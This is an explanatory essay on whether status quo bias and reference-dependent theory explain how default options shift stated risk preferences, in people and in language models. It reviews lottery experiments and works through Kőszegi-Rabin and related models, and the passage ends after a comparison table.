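# Default options and risk attitude: does status quo bias explain shifts in a language model's stated preferences?

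## Status quo bias, risk attitude and a model's stated preferences

Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is already in place or will take effect unless the chooser changes it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) were the first to show it in controlled experiments, in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. The bias complicates the study of risk attitude because someone who keeps a risky option they already have may look more willing to take risks than they are. Researchers now ask large language models to choose between gambles, and the same problem arises there.

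An experimenter can offer you a choice between £5 for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of £10 in three ways. She can ask which you prefer, hand you the £5 and offer to swap it for the gamble, or hand you a ticket for the gamble and offer to swap it for £5. These versions differ only in the default, which is the option that takes effect unless you change it.

Economists call any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities a lottery, so the sure £5 is a lottery with a single prize at 100%. A lottery's expected value is the sum of each prize times its probability. For the gamble, that is 0.5 × £10 + 0.5 × £0 = £5, the same as the sure amount. A person's risk attitude here is risk-averse if they take the £5, risk-seeking if they take the gamble, and risk-neutral if they don't mind which they get. The gamble is also a mean-preserving spread of the £5, which means its possible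 outcomes are further apart but have the same average. A 25% chance of £20 would spread them further.

A choice between a safer and a riskier option is weak evidence of risk attitude unless both have the same average return. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine inheriting money and choosing between shares in a moderate-risk and a high-risk company. When neither was marked as the status quo, 40% chose the high-risk company (10 of 25). When the inheritance was already invested in that company, 56% did (27 of 48). But by the stated odds, the high-risk shares would gain 28% on average and the moderate-risk shares 9%, so a student could keep the high-risk shares for the return alone.

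In the standard theory of choice, the default should make no difference, since £10 is worth the same whoever held the ticket beforehand. Reference-dependent theories instead hold that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Dean (2022), in *Reference Point Effects*, notes that this point might be what you have, what you get if you do nothing, or what you expect. He describes an experiment in which one group received 3,500 agoras (Israeli small change) and chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of winning 1,500 or losing 500. Another group started with nothing and chose between 4,000 for certain and an even chance of 5,000 or 3,000. The final sums were the same for both groups, but 38% of the first group chose the gamble, which they could see as risking a loss, compared with 54% of the second.

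The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The ratio of the two weights is λ, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. For someone who holds £5 and has λ = 2, the gamble offers an even chance of gaining £5 or losing £5. The loss counts as 10, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, and the person keeps the £5. The calculation is harder for someone who holds the ticket, because their reference point is uncertain and could be £0 or £10. The Kőszegi-Rabin model allows for such a reference point by assuming that people measure outcomes against what they expect.

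### What "default" can mean

Giving someone a lottery ticket is only one way to set a default. The default is then something they already own, and people tend to value things more when they own them (the endowment effect). Dean reports an experiment with gambles in which people would pay $3.76 for a 50% chance of $10 but wanted $4.59 to sell one. Both prices are below the expected value of $5, so owning the ticket made people less risk-averse but not risk-seeking. Economists still disagree about how much of the endowment effect remains when participants get careful instructions, though it seems to persist for lotteries.

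A default can also be whatever happens if the chooser does nothing. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) uses the word in this sense, as does *Status Quo Bias* (Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor, 2013), which observes that investing and insuring are both choices between a safe and a risky alternative and differ only in the default. A saver with cash has to act to take on risk, while a householder without insurance has to act to get rid of it. Doing nothing usually means keeping what you have, but a tenant may have to sign something to stay in their home. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021), which replicates four of the 1988 questions, distinguishes status quo bias from the preference for inaction and cites some evidence that the two operate independently.

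Finally, a default can be a recommendation. A pre-ticked box on a form suggests that the designer thinks most people should leave it ticked.

These meanings match three channels that Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call endowment, ease and endorsement. They pooled 58 datasets from human studies. For yes-or-no outcomes, pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points compared with making people opt in. Effects were larger where coders judged that a default worked through endowment or endorsement. Ease made no detectable difference, though few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

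An experimenter can easily separate these meanings in a prompt by telling a language model that it owns a ticket, that the ticket will be played unless it answers otherwise, or that an adviser suggests the ticket. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tried four wordings, including one in which a value is "pre-selected for you" and one in which "the system suggests" it. The first is mostly about inaction, and the second is a recommendation. None of the four describes the model as owning anything, so a result from those prompts is weak evidence about an endowment effect.

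### How a language model comes to state a preference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model of choice. If the options carry the labels A and B, with scores *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, and the other tokens have negligible probability, then

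P(A) = exp(*u*<sub>A</sub>/τ) / [exp(*u*<sub>A</sub>/τ) + exp(*u*<sub>B</sub>/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. At τ = 1 a lead of one point gives A a probability of 73%. As τ approaches zero, A wins every time, however small its lead.

The scores come from two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which, according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), enables it to play many characters by predicting what each might say. Post-training then selects one of them, the helpful Assistant who answers users. It can include further training on curated conversations, rewards based on human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the Assistant should behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a similar hypothesis, the Persona Selection Model, in which post-training selects and refines a character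 the model had already learned to simulate. Developers also shape the character deliberately. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three models 11 different personas, from humorous to malevolent, and describe such training as affecting the assistant's apparent values as well as its manner. So a model's "preference" for the £5 is in practice the Assistant's answer, and different post-training might change it.

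There are several ways to get that answer, and the simplest is a forced choice. The prompts in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describe two states of the world, ask which the model would prefer, and request only "A" or "B"; another version lets the model reason in writing before it answers. A forced choice does not let the model express indifference, which is a sensible response to two lotteries with the same expected value. One format in *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the replies "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide". A rating scale also records how strong the preference is. *GYROval* (2026), reviewing earlier work, finds that forcing a choice changes what models answer, and that studies disagree about the direction of the change.

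Researchers can also ask a model an open question and judge its reply. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) collected more than 500 dilemmas written by people, including one about paying to retrain for a new career, and had another model compare how risky the resulting advice was.

A single answer is little evidence of how firm a preference is, so many studies ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. They should also swap the order of the options. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, six of the seven models whose internal scores they could read leaned towards whichever came first. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 questionnaire always listed the status quo option first, so reusing their wording on a model would mix the effect of the default with the effect of its position.

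Where a developer exposes the probabilities of A and B, researchers can read them directly instead of counting repeated answers. They can also ask the model to put percentages on its own choices, as *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) does with brands of nappies, but this is a different measure. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model repeatedly asked for one travel destination kept giving the same answer, but when asked to write out a distribution, it included many airports. Researchers who report that a model "prefers the gamble 60% of the time" therefore need to state how they measured it.

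All of these are stated preferences, since nothing happens to the model as a result. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by contrast, makes the model carry out whichever task it picks. A question about £5 has no such consequence, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students weren't paid either.

### Following a default, flipping, and changing risk attitude

Suppose a model gives the gamble a probability of 30% when neither option is the default, and 45% when the gamble is the default. The default pull is the difference, 15 points, which is how Montero-Porras and colleagues compute it. The 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues report for people aren't directly comparable, because they compare opting out with opting in. With the gamble as the default, the model is more likely to choose it, but still chooses the £5 more often than not.

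If the probability had risen to 55%, the majority choice would have flipped from the safer option to the riskier one. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2020) found such a flip in people given a risky lottery as their default. They observed it at the group level, since each person chose only once.

A bias can greatly change the probabilities a model assigns to its options without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines Jev, a model that returns probabilities along with its choice. Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability on the risky option by 34 points on average, but Jev still chose the certain option almost every time. In an edited version of the scenario, the same change lowered the probability by about 11 points. These tests changed the wording of outcomes, not a default, but the same distinction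 between probabilities and choices applies to defaults. At a temperature near zero, choices alone can be misleading because a move from 49% to 51% looks like a complete reversal, while one from 5% to 45% looks like no change.

Even if the model clearly switched to preferring the gamble when the gamble was the default, this would not show that it had become risk-seeking. The obvious check is to also test it with the £5 as the default. If the probability that the model chooses the gamble rises from 30% to 55% when the gamble is the default, and falls to 5% when the £5 is, then the model follows defaults in both directions and its risk attitude may not have changed. A changed risk attitude should also appear in other lotteries with no default or in the advice the model gives.

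There is good reason to doubt that we can learn much about the rest of a model's behaviour from seeing a default change its lottery choices. Fish and colleagues tested 54 models and analysed the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. A model's answers to survey questions about risk-taking predicted how risky its advice was, but its choices between lotteries did not, even when nobody was manipulating them. Most Anthropic models, for example, were relatively tolerant of risk on the surveys but relatively averse to it on the lotteries.

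The same study found that, at small stakes, models often treated the lotteries as maths problems and picked the higher expected value. Differences between models appeared only at stakes of $1,000 or more. This is a problem for the £5 question, because both options have an expected value of £5. A model might choose the default only because it has no other reason to prefer either option, which would be a much weaker finding than a default that overcomes a real preference for safety.

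### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied whether the safe or the risky option was a language model's default and then measured the model's stated risk attitude. So it seems untested whether status quo bias, as reference-dependent theory explains it, accounts for shifts in a model's stated preferences between safe and risky options. A direct test would ask a model the three versions of the £5 question, at higher stakes and with the order of the options swapped, and compare its answers.

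Several studies come close to this question. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) found considerable status quo bias when models divided a safety budget, a task without safe or risky lotteries. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) swaps the status quo label between two options and has the model answer on a seven-point scale, again without measuring risk attitude. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) found models much more susceptible than people to defaults and suggestions when choosing from tables of options. Montero-Porras and colleagues studied games about shared resources. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) uses the closest materials, adapting Samuelson and Zeckhauser's investment question into a neutral version and two status quo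 versions, but it asked models to predict what people would choose rather than state their own preferences.

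## Experiments on people whose default is a risky option

Economists have run a close version of the missing experiment with people. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou gave one group a risky lottery, offered to swap it for a safer one with the same expected value, and compared the group's choices with those of people who started with neither. Most of those given the risky lottery kept it, while most of the others chose the safer one. Other researchers have used shares, coins and urns of coloured balls. In some of their experiments, a risky default changed the majority choice. In others, it made people less cautious without changing the majority choice.

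### One choice for real money

The experiment took place at the University of St Andrews between May 2018 and April 2019. Each person made one choice and received whatever prize their lottery paid, plus £2 for turning up. Lottery A paid £2 with a probability of 5/20, £4 with a probability of 5/20 and £6 with a probability of 10/20, so its expected value was

0.25 × £2 + 0.25 × £4 + 0.5 × £6 = £4.50.

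Lottery B also had three prizes and an expected value of £4.50, but it was a mean-preserving spread of A. Its top prize was larger than £6, and it gave a smaller chance of winning more than £3. In the standard theory, a risk-averse person should choose A whether or not they already hold B.

Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou also wanted to know whether status quo bias is stronger than the decoy effect, which is the tendency to favour an option more when a clearly inferior version of it is also on offer. They added a third lottery with the same top prize as A but worse odds. One group chose between A and B, and a second group chose between all three. Each person in the third group opened an envelope containing a printed card for lottery B, and two minutes later saw the same three lotteries on screen. The experimenters had explained at the start that they would come to the desk and replace the card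 of anyone who chose a different lottery, so switching took almost no effort.

| Group | Chose A (safer) | Chose B (riskier) | Chose the inferior lottery | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lotteries, no default | 66% | 34% | – | 74 |
| Three lotteries, no default | 54% | 45% | 1% | 78 |
| Three lotteries, B as default | 37% | 61% | 2% | 59 |

The main comparison is between the first and third groups, where B's share rose from 34% to 61% (p = 0.003, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the groups' preferences were the same). But the third group had both an extra lottery and a default. Of the 27-point rise, 11 points appeared when the extra lottery was added, and only 16 appeared with the envelope.

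The second and third groups differ only in the default, so they make the better comparison. A's share fell from 54% in the second group to 37% in the third, with p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A rough 95% interval for the 16-point rise in B's share is about zero to 33 points. The third group's majority for B is also a little uncertain (p = 0.067 against an even split).

The extra lottery also seemed, unexpectedly, to help B, whereas the decoy effect predicts that an inferior version of A should help A. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou suggest that it may have acted as a decoy for B instead, because B had a larger top prize than either of the others. The change could also be due to chance (p = 0.138). Nobody held B with only A as the alternative, so we don't know how strong the default's effect would have been in that simpler choice.

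The same problem affects their estimate of how many people changed their attitude to risk. They calculate that the default could have caused up to 44% of risk-averse people to become risk-seeking, using (0.66 − 0.37)/0.66. The figure is 31% with the second group as the baseline.

No group had A as its default. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou recognised that the design would normally include such a group, but thought it unnecessary given their results. It would have been useful here, because people who stick with whatever default they are given should also stick with A. There is a hint of this in their 2017 pilot, which used two other lotteries with equal expected values. The default seems to have been the lottery with the smaller top prize and the better chance of winning something. Its share rose from 64% to 80% when it was the default, but the groups had only 31 and 40 people, and the difference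 was not significant (p = 0.18).

### The reasons people gave

After drawing a numbered ball to determine their prize, people wrote down why they had chosen their lottery. Many said they had worked out that A and B had the same expected value, so thinking that B paid more on average probably wasn't their reason for keeping it.

In the two-lottery group, 31% of those who gave a usable answer said they wanted the largest possible prize or called themselves risk-seeking, compared with 68% when B was the default. The share who wanted the best chance of winning their lottery's top prize, or called themselves risk-averse, fell from 55% to 32%. Only one person in the default group mentioned the convenience of keeping their card. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou conclude that most people who kept B had thought about switching, and that holding B made its large top prize more important to them.

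This is plausible, but the answers are weak evidence for it. In the second group, which had no default, 53% already cited the largest prize. With only 60 and 47 usable answers, the rise from 53% to 68% could be due to chance. People also gave their reasons after choosing and after learning what they had won. Anyone who had kept B could easily cite its top prize, its main advantage over A, even if something else had made them keep it.

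### Shares and bonds with the same average return

The 1988 questionnaire contains a similar comparison that is easy to miss. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave it to 486 students in classes at Boston University and Harvard, and each student saw only one version of each question. Instead of the two kinds of shares with unequal average returns, some students chose between the moderate-risk shares and Treasury bonds with a "nearly certain" return of 9%. The shares had a 50% chance of gaining 30%, a 20% chance of staying level and a 30% chance of losing 20%, so their average return was

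0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% − 0.3 × 20% = 9%.

This is the same as the return on the bonds, so the shares are very nearly a mean-preserving spread of them. When neither was the status quo, 47% of students chose the shares (16 of 34). When the inheritance was already in the shares, 63% did (19 of 30). The difference was again 16 points, and the majority choice shifted from the safer option to the riskier one, but with about 30 students in each group, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

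When the bonds were the default, 49% of students (31 of 63) chose the shares, about the same as with no default. In the choice between the two kinds of shares, making the high-risk shares the default raised the percentage of students choosing them by 16 points, while making the moderate-risk shares the default lowered it by only 3 points, to 37%. In both pairs, the riskier default changed students' choices more than the safer one did.

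The results were less consistent when there were more options. With three options, 25% of students chose the high-risk shares when there was no default and 50% chose them when they were the default, but only 18 students saw the second version. With four options, the figures were 18% and 28%.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the four-option version with 316 online participants, who had to identify the status quo correctly before they could choose. Each investment was more popular as the default than with no default, but the differences were not significant for the moderate-risk and high-risk shares. Making an investment the default multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.31 to 1.85, depending on the investment. If 25% of people would otherwise choose an option, that would be a rise to between 30% and 38%.

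Xiao and colleagues tested four questions and count this one among the three that replicated; the exception was the choice of car colour. Their conclusion is reasonable for status quo bias across the four investments. But they did not use the two-option versions, so they did not retest whether a default can change the majority choice between the shares and the bonds.

### A reference point without ownership

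In the St Andrews experiment, people physically held the risky lottery. Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tried to change people's reference point without giving them anything. He worried that someone who receives a ticket might see it as a gift and be reluctant to give it up, so he called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" and never mentioned trading.

Sprenger's main experiment had 136 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. Each student filled in lists of choices in which Option A stayed the same while Option B changed from row to row. For one group, Option A was a sure amount, such as $10, and Option B was a chance of $30 that rose from 0% to 100%. A risk-neutral person would switch to the gamble at about 33%, where its expected value reaches $10. For the other group, Option A was a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $30, and Option B was a sure amount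 that rose from nothing to $30. A risk-neutral person would switch to the sure amount at $15. Sprenger paid each student for one randomly selected choice.

Sprenger analysed the 122 students who switched only once in every list. Those with a fixed gamble were close to risk-neutral, while those with a fixed sure amount were clearly risk-averse. He describes the second group as three to four times more likely to show risk aversion, but these figures are odds ratios. The second group's share of risk-averse answers was nearly twice the first group's.

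The result also held for 76 people who did both tasks. When $10 was fixed, they wanted on average a 54% chance of $30 before giving it up, a gamble with an expected value of about $16. When the gamble was fixed, they valued a 31% chance of $30 at $10, slightly more than its expected value of about $9. The difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), and because the same people did both tasks, it can't be due to one group being more cautious.

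Sprenger's fixed option may not count as a default, since nobody owned it or received it by doing nothing. He assumes that people treated it as their reference point because it came first and stayed the same. For about half the students in the main experiment, he stapled miniature banknotes or a picture of the gamble to the sheet, so that they had to hold Option A while making their first few choices, but this made virtually no difference.

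The two tasks also differ in that one varies a probability and the other an amount of money. Researchers had long known that lists of probabilities produce more risk-averse answers, and had proposed several explanations besides a change in reference point. An experimenter who measures a language model's risk attitude with a list of this kind may likewise get a different answer depending on which option she keeps fixed, even if she never mentions a default.

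### Safe and risky starting points

Sprenger's fixed option was either certain or risky. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2021), in *An endowment effect for risk levels*, asked whether the amount of risk in the starting position also matters. They gave 292 people from farming villages in eastern Uganda ten coins each, worth about a day's wage in total, to divide between a safe basket and a risky one. Coins in the safe basket kept their value, while those in the risky basket had an 80% chance of all doubling in value and a 20% chance of all becoming worthless.

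Everyone had the same options, but the coins started in different places. In the safe version, nine coins began in the safe basket and one in the risky basket. The risky version reversed this. In the neutral version, each basket held one coin and the other eight lay between them.

On average, people risked 4.99 coins from the safe start, 5.96 from the neutral one and 6.37 from the risky one. The difference between the safe and risky starts was 1.4 coins, or about half a standard deviation (p = 0.001). Most of that difference came from the safe start. Starting with nine coins at risk raised the average by only 0.41 coins compared with the neutral version, which was not significant (p = 0.345).

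The risky start made both extreme choices more common, which the averages don't show. From that start, 22% of people risked all ten coins, compared with 5% from the neutral start. Another 11% went from having nearly everything at risk to risking nothing, while 3% risked nothing from the neutral start. Only 12 of the 113 people given the risky start left the coins where they were, so simple inertia is unlikely to explain most of their choices.

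Clist and colleagues could not have observed a change from risk aversion to risk seeking, because taking more risk always paid more on average. Each risked coin had an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 coins, so a risk-neutral person would have risked all ten. All three groups risked well under ten on average. The experiment therefore shows only that the risky start made people less risk-averse than the safe start did.

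In the 1988 questionnaire, by contrast, the risky default had more effect than the safe one. Both patterns are uncertain because the 1988 groups were small and the Ugandan neutral version may not have been entirely neutral. People had to move eight coins in that version before they had a complete choice. An experiment on a language model should therefore include a safe default, a risky default and no default. With only two of these, researchers could miss most of the effect or attribute it to the wrong default.

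Clist and colleagues then repeated the task after telling people the most popular choice in another session. People moved towards it by about 0.37 coins for every coin of difference. Over a gap of eight coins, that would be a shift of about three coins, roughly twice the effect of the starting position. Other people's choices therefore seem to have mattered more than where the coins began.

### Options with unknown odds

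People also tend to avoid ambiguous options, whose probabilities they don't know. In *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, Roca, Hogarth and Maule tested whether people would still avoid an ambiguous option if they already held one. In the first of three experiments, 180 students at Leeds imagined winning £10 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 balls in unknown proportions.

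With no default, 39% of students chose the ambiguous urn (28 of 72). When students already had a ticket for that urn and could exchange it, 59% kept it (24 of 41). When they had also picked their colour before hearing about the other urn, 75% kept it (50 of 67). Roca and colleagues suggest that picking a colour made students imagine playing and expect more regret if they gave up a winning ticket. However, each version had its own session, so differences between sessions could have contributed to the results.

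The other two experiments offered a chance of real payment, and gave students either a ticket the experimenter had assigned or one they had chosen from three ambiguous games. These are the shares who preferred the ambiguous option in the first part of each experiment:

| Experiment | No default | Assigned default | Self-chosen default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles with coloured balls (78 students) | 43% | 52% | 71% |
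| The same gambles described as investments (86 students) | 35% | 47% | 59% |

The self-chosen defaults had a significant effect, but the assigned ones did not. Only 16 or 17 students had an assigned default in each experiment, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, assigning someone an option seems to have a weaker effect than letting them choose it first. This is relevant to language models because telling a model that it holds a ticket is like assigning it a default, while letting it pick an option earlier in the conversation is closer to a self-chosen default.

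Roca and colleagues also had each student choose both with and without a default. Between 17% and 36% of decisions changed, depending on the group, and about three-quarters or more of those changes were in the direction that status quo bias predicts. Multiplying the two figures for each group shows that students kept an ambiguous option they would otherwise have rejected in about 14% to 28% of decisions. Some students may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so the true effect could be larger.

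These experiments measured attitudes to unknown odds, which differ from attitudes to a wider spread of known odds. The distinction may matter a lot, because Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, found no status quo bias when both options had known odds or both had unknown odds. The bias appeared only when one option had known odds and the other had unknown odds, whichever was the default. They suggest that people may favour the status quo when the options are dissimilar. That is hard to reconcile with the St Andrews result, where both lotteries had known odds, unless their different top prizes and chances of winning made them dissimilar enough.

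### How often a risky default changes the majority choice

Only two of these comparisons test whether a default can reverse people's risk attitude when the odds are known and the average payoffs are equal: lotteries A and B at St Andrews, and the moderate-risk shares and bonds in 1988. The majority switched to the riskier option in both, but neither change is statistically significant once we isolate the effect of the default. So they provide only weak evidence that a default can cause this reversal.

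Whether the majority flips also depends on how popular the risky option was to begin with. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the results of all their questions:

share as the default = 0.177 + 0.83 × share with no default.

By this rule, an option in a two-way choice will win a majority as the default if at least about 39% of people choose it when there is no default. Lottery B had 45% support when the extra lottery was available, so the rule predicts 55% support as the default, somewhat below the 61% that Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou observed. But B had only 34% support against A alone, and from that figure the rule predicts 46%. If they had handed out B with A as the only alternative, most people might well have swapped it. The rule is only a rough guide because it comes from unpaid questions on subjects as different as investments and car colours.

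There is better evidence that people become less risk-averse when their starting point is risky. Sprenger found this both between groups and within individuals, and Clist and colleagues found it in Uganda by comparing risky and safe starts. But even with a risky start, Sprenger's participants were close to risk-neutral on average, and the Ugandan participants were still risk-averse.

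## What reference-dependent theory predicts when the risky option is the default

A risky default seems to make people less cautious, and in two comparisons most people with a risky default kept it. Reference-dependent theory easily explains the reduced caution. It needs a further assumption to explain why most people kept the risky option, because loss aversion alone can make a risk-averse person indifferent between the two options but can't make them prefer the riskier one. That assumption can be either about how people compare outcomes or how strongly they feel large gains and losses.

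### The Kőszegi-Rabin model

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, assume that people care about how much money they end up with and also about how it compares with what they expected. For someone with reference point r, the value of an outcome x is

u(x|r) = m(x) + μ(m(x) − m(r)).

The first term, m(x), is the value of the money itself, and the second is the feeling of gain or loss. In the simplest version, μ(z) = z for gains and μ(z) = λz for losses. For sums around $100 or $1,000, Kőszegi and Rabin take m(x) = x, because amounts that small barely change how much someone values an extra dollar.

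The reference point can itself be a lottery. The model then compares every possible outcome with every possible reference amount, as if two independent draws determined them, and takes the average:

U(F|G) = Σ F(x) G(r) u(x|r), summed over all x and r.

Here F(x) is the probability that the chosen lottery pays x, and G(r) is the probability of r in the reference lottery.

Consider the choice between £5 for certain and a 50% chance of £10, for someone with λ = 2. If the £5 is their reference point, keeping it brings no gain or loss and is worth 5. The gamble is worth

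0.5 × (10 + 5) + 0.5 × (0 − 2 × 5) = 2.5,

so they keep the £5.

If the gamble is their reference point, there are four equally likely comparisons when they keep the ticket:

| The ticket pays | They compare it with | Value |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 | 10 |
| £10 | £0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| £0 | £10 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| £0 | £0 | 0 |

Keeping the ticket is worth 2.5 on average. If they swap it for £5, half the time they compare the £5 with £10, which gives 5 − 10 = −5, and half the time they compare it with £0, which gives 5 + 5 = 10. The average is again 2.5. They are now indifferent, so the risky default has removed their risk aversion without making them risk-seeking. This holds for any λ, because both options are worth 7.5 − 2.5λ.

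The £5 loses its advantage because it no longer protects the person from feeling a loss. Someone who expected to have £5 can avoid any loss by keeping it, but someone who expected a chance of £10 will be partly disappointed with £5, just as they would be if the ticket lost. Kőszegi and Rabin call this an endowment effect for risk, meaning that people are less averse to a risk when they already expected it than when it is new.

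The model also predicts prices for the ticket. With λ = 2, someone without a ticket would pay at most £4 for one, while someone who expected to have one would sell it for £5, its expected value. Both prices are slightly higher than those in the experiment Dean reports, but the gap between them is similar.

The same pattern appears when both options are risky. Suppose one lottery pays £10 or £4 with equal probability, and the other pays £10 with 70% probability and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected value of £7. With λ = 2, someone who expects the safer lottery values it at 5.5 and the riskier one at 4.9. Someone who expects the riskier lottery values both at 4.9. Sprenger tested this kind of prediction by having students trade between two gambles, and the results generally supported it.

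### Loss aversion alone cannot produce a flip

In the simple version of the model, a risky default can at most produce indifference, as in these examples, because of the shape of u(x|r).

Suppose that λ is at least 1 and that m is concave, meaning that each extra pound adds no more value than the one before. Both are standard assumptions, and m(x) = x satisfies the second. The function μ is also concave, because its slope falls from λ to 1 as losses turn into gains. It is also increasing, and an increasing concave function of a concave function is concave. So μ(m(x) − m(r)) is concave in x, and adding m(x) keeps it concave. This holds for every r, so it also holds for the average over any reference lottery G:

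V(x) = Σ G(r) u(x|r), summed over all r.

The value of a lottery is the average of V(x) over its prizes. Moving the prizes further apart without changing their mean can't raise the average of a concave function. If B is a mean-preserving spread of A, then

U(B|G) ≤ U(A|G)

for every G, including B itself. A person with these preferences never strictly prefers the riskier lottery, whichever one they hold. If m curves at all over the relevant range of prizes, they strictly prefer the safer one.

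Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou come to a different conclusion about their St Andrews experiment. They assume that the reference point is the £2 show-up fee when there is no default, and lottery B plus the £2 when B is the default. They say the model then predicts that people choose A without a default and B when B is the default, for any λ above 1 and several standard families of utility function, including the logarithm. The prediction of A is correct for any strictly concave m, because nobody can end up with less than £2, so every prize is a gain. But the proof above shows that the model can't predict the choice of B when B is the default, for any concave m.

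A calculation with logarithmic utility shows the problem. Adding a £2 fee to both options in the £5 question makes the choice one between £7 for certain and an even chance of £12 or £2. If the gamble is the reference point, m(x) = ln(x) and λ = 2, keeping the gamble is worth 1.14 and switching to the sure amount is worth 2.03, so the person switches.

Their paper still seems to be a working paper. Georgios Gerasimou's University of Glasgow page did not list it among his publications in July 2026, and there seems to be no published correction. The error is in the explanation and does not affect the experimental results.

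It does change what those results imply about the theory. If everyone who held B were indifferent and chose at random, about half would keep it. The observed share was higher, but the difference fell just short of significance. So the simple model may not be far wrong about the average person, even though it can't explain a real preference for B.

### Comparing outcomes state by state

Changing what the person compares can produce a flip. In the Kőszegi-Rabin model, someone who keeps a losing ticket can feel disappointed because it might have won. Sugden (2003) proposed instead that people compare what they get with what the reference lottery would have paid on the same draw. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden built this idea into third-generation prospect theory. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) sets out both this theory and the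 Kőszegi-Rabin model.

With this comparison, keeping the ticket can't produce a gain or a loss, because its payout always matches the reference. Adding the value of the money itself, as before, makes it worth its expected value of 5. Someone who swaps it for £5 is £5 worse off whenever the ticket would have won and £5 better off whenever it would have lost. With λ = 2, swapping is worth

0.5 × (5 − 10) + 0.5 × (5 + 5) = 2.5.

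They clearly prefer the gamble when it is the default, and they prefer the £5 by the same margin when the £5 is the default.

This holds for any two different lotteries with the same expected value if m(x) = x and λ > 1. The gains and losses from switching cancel out on average before weighting, so giving losses more weight makes switching unattractive.

The St Andrews procedure may have encouraged this kind of comparison. The experimenters told people in advance which numbered balls won which prizes, so someone who swapped lottery B for A could work out what B would have paid.

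Kőszegi and Rabin accept that comparing outcomes state by state is sometimes more realistic than their own approach. But they think people also feel disappointed when a lottery they kept turns out badly, and Sugden's model leaves this out. They also find it implausible that someone would become "very risk loving" when offered a sure amount in place of their lottery.

Selling prices partly support that objection. With λ = 2, someone who compares state by state would want at least £6 for a ticket with an expected value of £5. If the model leaves out the separate value of the money, as third-generation prospect theory does, the minimum is £6.67. The sellers in Dean's example wanted less than the expected value, and the average seller in Chapman and colleagues' surveys wanted 90% of it. Sprenger's participants valued a gamble at slightly more than its expected value when it was the fixed option,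 but the difference was much smaller than this model predicts. Some individuals may still compare state by state.

### Diminishing sensitivity

The other way to predict a flip is to assume that each extra pound of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losing a second £5 then feels less bad than losing the first. Kahneman and Tversky included this diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory in 1979, and the general form of the Kőszegi-Rabin model also allows for it.

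For example, let μ(z) = √z for gains and −2√|z| for losses, keep m(x) = x, and go back to comparing independent draws. If the gamble is the reference point, keeping it is worth

0.25 × [10 + (10 + √10) + (0 − 2√10) + 0] ≈ 4.21.

Swapping it for £5 is worth

0.5 × (5 + √5) + 0.5 × (5 − 2√5) ≈ 3.88.

The person prefers the gamble. If they take the £5, they end up £5 away from either amount they had in mind. If they keep the ticket, half of the comparisons show no difference and half show a difference of £10. A £10 difference feels only about 1.4 times as strong as a £5 one, so the gamble produces weaker feelings on average. Losses outweigh gains under both options, so the one with weaker feelings is less unpleasant.

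The proof no longer applies because μ is not concave for losses. It gets steeper as a loss approaches zero, so a person may accept more risk for a chance to avoid the loss altogether.

The three versions give these values for the £5 and the gamble when λ = 2. The column for a reference point of £0 shows what each version predicts if someone with no default compares everything with having nothing.

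| Version | Reference £0: £5 / gamble | Reference £5: £5 / gamble | Reference gamble: £5 / gamble | Lowest price for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, independent draws | 10 / 10 | 5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | £5.00 |
| Loss aversion, state by state | 10 / 10 | 5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 5 | £6.00 |
| Diminishing sensitivity, independent draws | 7.24 / 6.58 | 5 / 3.88 | 3.88 / 4.21 | £5.24 |

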